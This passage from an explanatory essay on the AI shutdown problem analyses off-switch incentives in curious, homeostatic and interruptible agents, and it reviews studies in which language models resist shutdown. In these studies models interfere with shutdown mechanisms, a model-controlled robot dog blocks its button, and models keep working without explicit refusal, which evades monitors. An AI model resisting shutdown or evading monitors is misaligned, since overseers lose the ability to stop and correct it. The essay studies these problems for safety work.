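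$$\text{acting} = 2 + k \qquad\qquad \text{waiting} = 0.6\,(10 + k) = 6 + 0.6k$$

| Value of staying on, *k* | Acting | Waiting | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 20 | 22 | 18 | Act |

Once *k* exceeds 10, the robot has a reason to bypass its owner, even though it is as unsure about the action as before and its owner's judgement is perfect. A small reward can reach this threshold if it continues long enough. For example, a curiosity reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 if each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before.

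The threshold depends on how much the robot loses when somebody switches it off. If it can later resume exploring where it stopped and loses only a tenth of *k*, the threshold rises from 10 to 100. In Breakout, dying sent the curious agents back to a familiar start, and they learned to avoid it. A robot that restarts with its memory intact, in the room where it was working, would have less reason to avoid being switched off.

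The conflict also depends on the owner not sharing the robot's interest in exploring. If *k* were a real benefit to the owner, a well-informed owner would include it in the decision, and waiting would never be worse than acting.

Designers could try to cancel *k*. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give an agent a compensating reward when someone interrupts it. In our example, a reward of *k* at shutdown restores the original gain of 4 from waiting. But the designers would have to estimate *k*, which changes as the robot learns. If the reward were more than 10 + *k*, the robot would do best to switch itself off.

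*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the estimate by separating safety from the task reward and ranking safety higher, so no value of *k* could outweigh deference. However, training has to preserve that ranking. The paper also proves that no general procedure can verify that an arbitrary hacked agent is safe.

In the off-switch game, pressing the switch matters only as evidence about whether the action is good. But people often care about a request for its own sake. A guest who is sure the host would enjoy another song may still stop singing when asked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues along these lines that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably care whether it evades an order. A language model could plausibly learn such respect from human writing, whereas a curious robot that learned without text would have to get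 it from its designers or from experience.

### An editable preference may still resist editing

A classic active-inference agent has fixed preferences and no uncertainty about them. In the off-switch game, this puts it in the bottom row of the first table, where it has no positive reason to wait for a person and any human error gives it a reason not to. It is even further from the game's ideal because its preferences concern observations, which may have nothing to do with anyone's benefit, and it treats the switch like any other event with consequences.

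Suppose a tidying agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to seeing a clear floor and 0.1 to seeing toys on it. If it finishes the job, the preference part of its score is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If somebody switches it off halfway and it still counts the resulting state of the floor, that part is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Lower is better, so an available plan that blocks the switch would score better on preferences. An agent whose world model contains no switch can't make such a plan, but one that keeps learning may find out what the switch does. If somebody can pause the program, an engineer can safely edit the agent's preferences during the pause.

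Designers could instead make the agent unsure of its owner's wishes. The T-maze suggests how this might work if the cheese stands for a pleased owner, the shock for an annoyed one and the cue for asking first. The agent asks with its original preferences but guesses when they are squared, so a stronger preference for pleasing its owner makes it less likely to ask. It makes this mistake because it looks only one move ahead. If it planned both moves, it would ask with either set of preferences.

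Wilson and colleagues draw on the maze to argue more broadly that an agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, while one with some empowerment responds to direct external controls and to changes in its preferences. In their view, a highly empowered agent must be controlled through its own model, for example by social norms or changed preferences.

The maze provides little support for this, since Wilson and colleagues measured empowerment but didn't test any form of control. The agent's empowerment rose at the cue and vanished when it took the cheese, so on their account the right way to govern it would change with every move. External limits also work when the agent's empowerment is highest. If somebody locks it in at the cue, all three actions leave it where it is and its empowerment falls to 0.

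A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Once a robot learns to open doors, a locked door is a less reliable limit, so the robot's preferences matter more. But a robot with enough control to keep people away from its off switch could also keep them away from its preference file. This is a reason to get the preferences right before the robot has that much control, and to keep the external limits.

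### Would a need for a charged battery oppose shutdown?

Another proposal is to give a robot goals it can satisfy. Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps variables such as temperature near a target, called a setpoint. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) argues for AI with several homeostatic goals. An agent with a target of about 100 paperclips stops when it has them, while one designed to get as many as possible never stops. An agent that had met all its goals would rest, and Pihlakas expects it to have little reason to prevent people from changing its setpoints.

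Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, provide the mathematics. They define an animal's drive *D* as the distance between its internal state *H* and the setpoint, and its reward as the reduction in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal but has no reward value, or a negative one, for a full animal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an animal discounts later rewards, maximizing its reward also minimizes its discounted deviations from the setpoint.

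Whether a robot with a battery need would oppose shutdown depends on how that need is written into its reward function. Suppose the setpoint is 100 per cent, the robot can hold its battery at 90 per cent indefinitely, rewards and penalties at each step count 0.99 times as much as those at the step before, and there are none after shutdown. Under these assumptions, three ways of writing the need give three different answers.

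| What the robot's score counts at each step | Value of staying on | Value of shutdown | Effect of the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge it has, 0.9 | 90 | 0 | Opposes shutdown |
| The charge it lacks, −0.1 | −10 | 0 | Favours shutdown |
| The reduction in missing charge, 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

All three versions would send a robot with a low battery to the charger, and a person watching it recharge couldn't tell which one it used. Keramati and Gutkin's version is the safest here. Its total reward can never exceed the initial drive, so this need can contribute only a limited amount to *k*. A robot with a nearly full battery has almost nothing to gain from staying on.

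However, a robot with a low battery still has a reason to reach the charger before someone switches it off, and it may learn to act early. Keramati and Gutkin discuss animals whose body temperature fell after alcohol injections. When a cue announced each injection, the animals learned to counteract the fall in advance. Similarly, if a robot's drive still counted while the robot was off, it might learn that a person walking towards the switch in the evening means a flat battery by morning. Going to the charger first would be harmless, but the robot would have a reason to resist anyone who stood in the way.

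Having a body could matter here, since a physical robot has a battery that runs down and parts that break. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes homeostatic agents as having a "vulnerable" body. But designers can also give a program without a body the need to maintain itself, or build a robot without that need and have it charge on a timer.

Pihlakas accepts that changing setpoints remains a problem to work out and test. A limited goal doesn't by itself make an agent indifferent to edits. If an agent wants 100 paperclips and someone proposes to change the target to 50, the change would still be a loss under the agent's current goal. The limit reduces how much effort the agent would have reason to put into preventing the change.

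A commenter on the article worries that an agent wanting exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but averse to effort could make a copy of itself without that aversion and leave the copy to guard the bin relentlessly. Pihlakas replies that the agent would be responsible for its copy and would have other needs that the copy might harm, and adds that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This reply helps only if the designers have listed the needs that a relentless guard would violate.

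A limit on reward doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour in practice either. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. In each episode they could earn at most 0.75 from these needs, plus a separate reward for the task of fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Some agents also had an action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. These agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without that action.

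The reward didn't favour this result. In every layout Metoyer checked, reaching the goal could earn more reward than any plan that abandoned it, and the best plan used the reset once or twice on the way. The agents failed to learn this plan, and their choices stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored the task in every run of this game. A proof that a robot has little to gain by avoiding shutdown would likewise describe what an ideal agent would do with the reward, and a trained one may do something else.

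### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

A robot that learns throughout its life also learns from the times when people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off and brings it in, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The interruptions have changed what it prefers to do, even though it hasn't resisted anybody.

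Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions instead of an event in the world. When someone presses the button, the robot carries out a fixed routine, such as going back inside, as if it had chosen to. Whether it learns to avoid this depends on how it estimates the value of a situation. Two standard methods use the following targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{taken}})$$

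*Q*(*s'*, *a'*) is the estimated value of taking action *a'* in the next situation, and *γ* is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, which is still carrying in a box, so the forced retreats don't lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took. If half of the robot's actions outside were forced retreats, being outside looks half as good. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action it would have chosen without the override.

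The conditions are demanding. The world must be finite, and the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other and must keep trying every action. The override must also fail sometimes early in training, because a robot that is always stopped at the door can't learn what is outside. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised planner that no real computer could run, but leave open whether it holds for methods that adjust behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action. Developers use such methods in much of their reinforcement learning on language models.

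The proofs also assume that the same observation always earns the same reward, which isn't true for a curious robot. Its reward falls as it learns, and an interruption changes what it gets to learn. Even where the guarantee holds, the robot learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It therefore won't resist being switched off, but it won't prepare for it either, for example by putting down a pan of hot water before its owner switches it off at the usual time. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

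### What language models do when someone tells them to stop

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials testing whether 13 language models would allow shutdown. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

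Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for such behaviour than a drive to survive. In a similar setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would lead to shutdown. The researchers counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless attempt to hand in its answers early.

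| What the model knew | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come after the task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models also complied every time with the clearer instructions. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure puts the true failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only in this setting. The researchers conclude that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority. Gemini also often generated text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers don't claim their wording would work everywhere, and the clarified instructions that Palisade Research, a safety organisation, wrote for its own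 tests worked less well.

A commenter objects that trying to finish the task is what makes shutdown resistance worrying, since being switched off interferes with almost any task. Another commenter says this differs from a general tendency to survive, for which the experiment gives no evidence. Both points seem right. In the extended off-switch game, *k* can be the value of an unfinished job, and the robot needs no wish to survive in order to resist shutdown. The clearer instructions may have worked because the model took them to mean that the unfinished job no longer counted.

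Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. When the model saw a person press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot's rate differed from the simulation's, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. Although the robot had a body, a pretrained model made its decisions, so the result isn't evidence about developmental learners.

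A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates. It inserted stop requests into records of programming work and asked seven models how they would continue. Each model could check whether the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the combined rate of postponing, refusing or carrying on working was 0.8, 3.6 or 1.4 per cent, depending on the source of the records. The methods differ too much from those of the earlier studies for the lower rates to show that models have improved.

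The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the means of checking, and planted false stop requests in files the models had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks a model carries out by typing commands.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, without one | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
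| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The refusal rate of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, fell from 23 per cent to zero when it could verify the request, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance may have been reasonable caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, even for most of the false requests. When a model can't verify requests, a low refusal rate can mean that it is easy to fool. A household robot that any visitor could switch off by leaving a note would have the same fault.

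Doubt about whether the request is genuine doesn't explain every failure to stop, though. On records of real developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models sometimes wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, although such statements may not reveal the real cause. Biyani and colleagues also found that when models had no way to check the request, 77 per cent of failures on the programming benchmarks involved no explicit refusal or postponement, so a monitor that looked only for such statements would have missed them.

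No one seems to have published a shutdown test of a robot driven by intrinsic motivation. Researchers could run one in a playroom with two curious robots that have the same body, curiosity formula and toys. A person would occasionally switch each robot off. One would restart where it stopped, with its memory intact, and the other would lose what it had learned that day and restart in an empty corridor. If the value of exploring works as it does in the extended game, the robot that restarts in the corridor should learn to avoid the person with the switch, and the other should have much less reason to.
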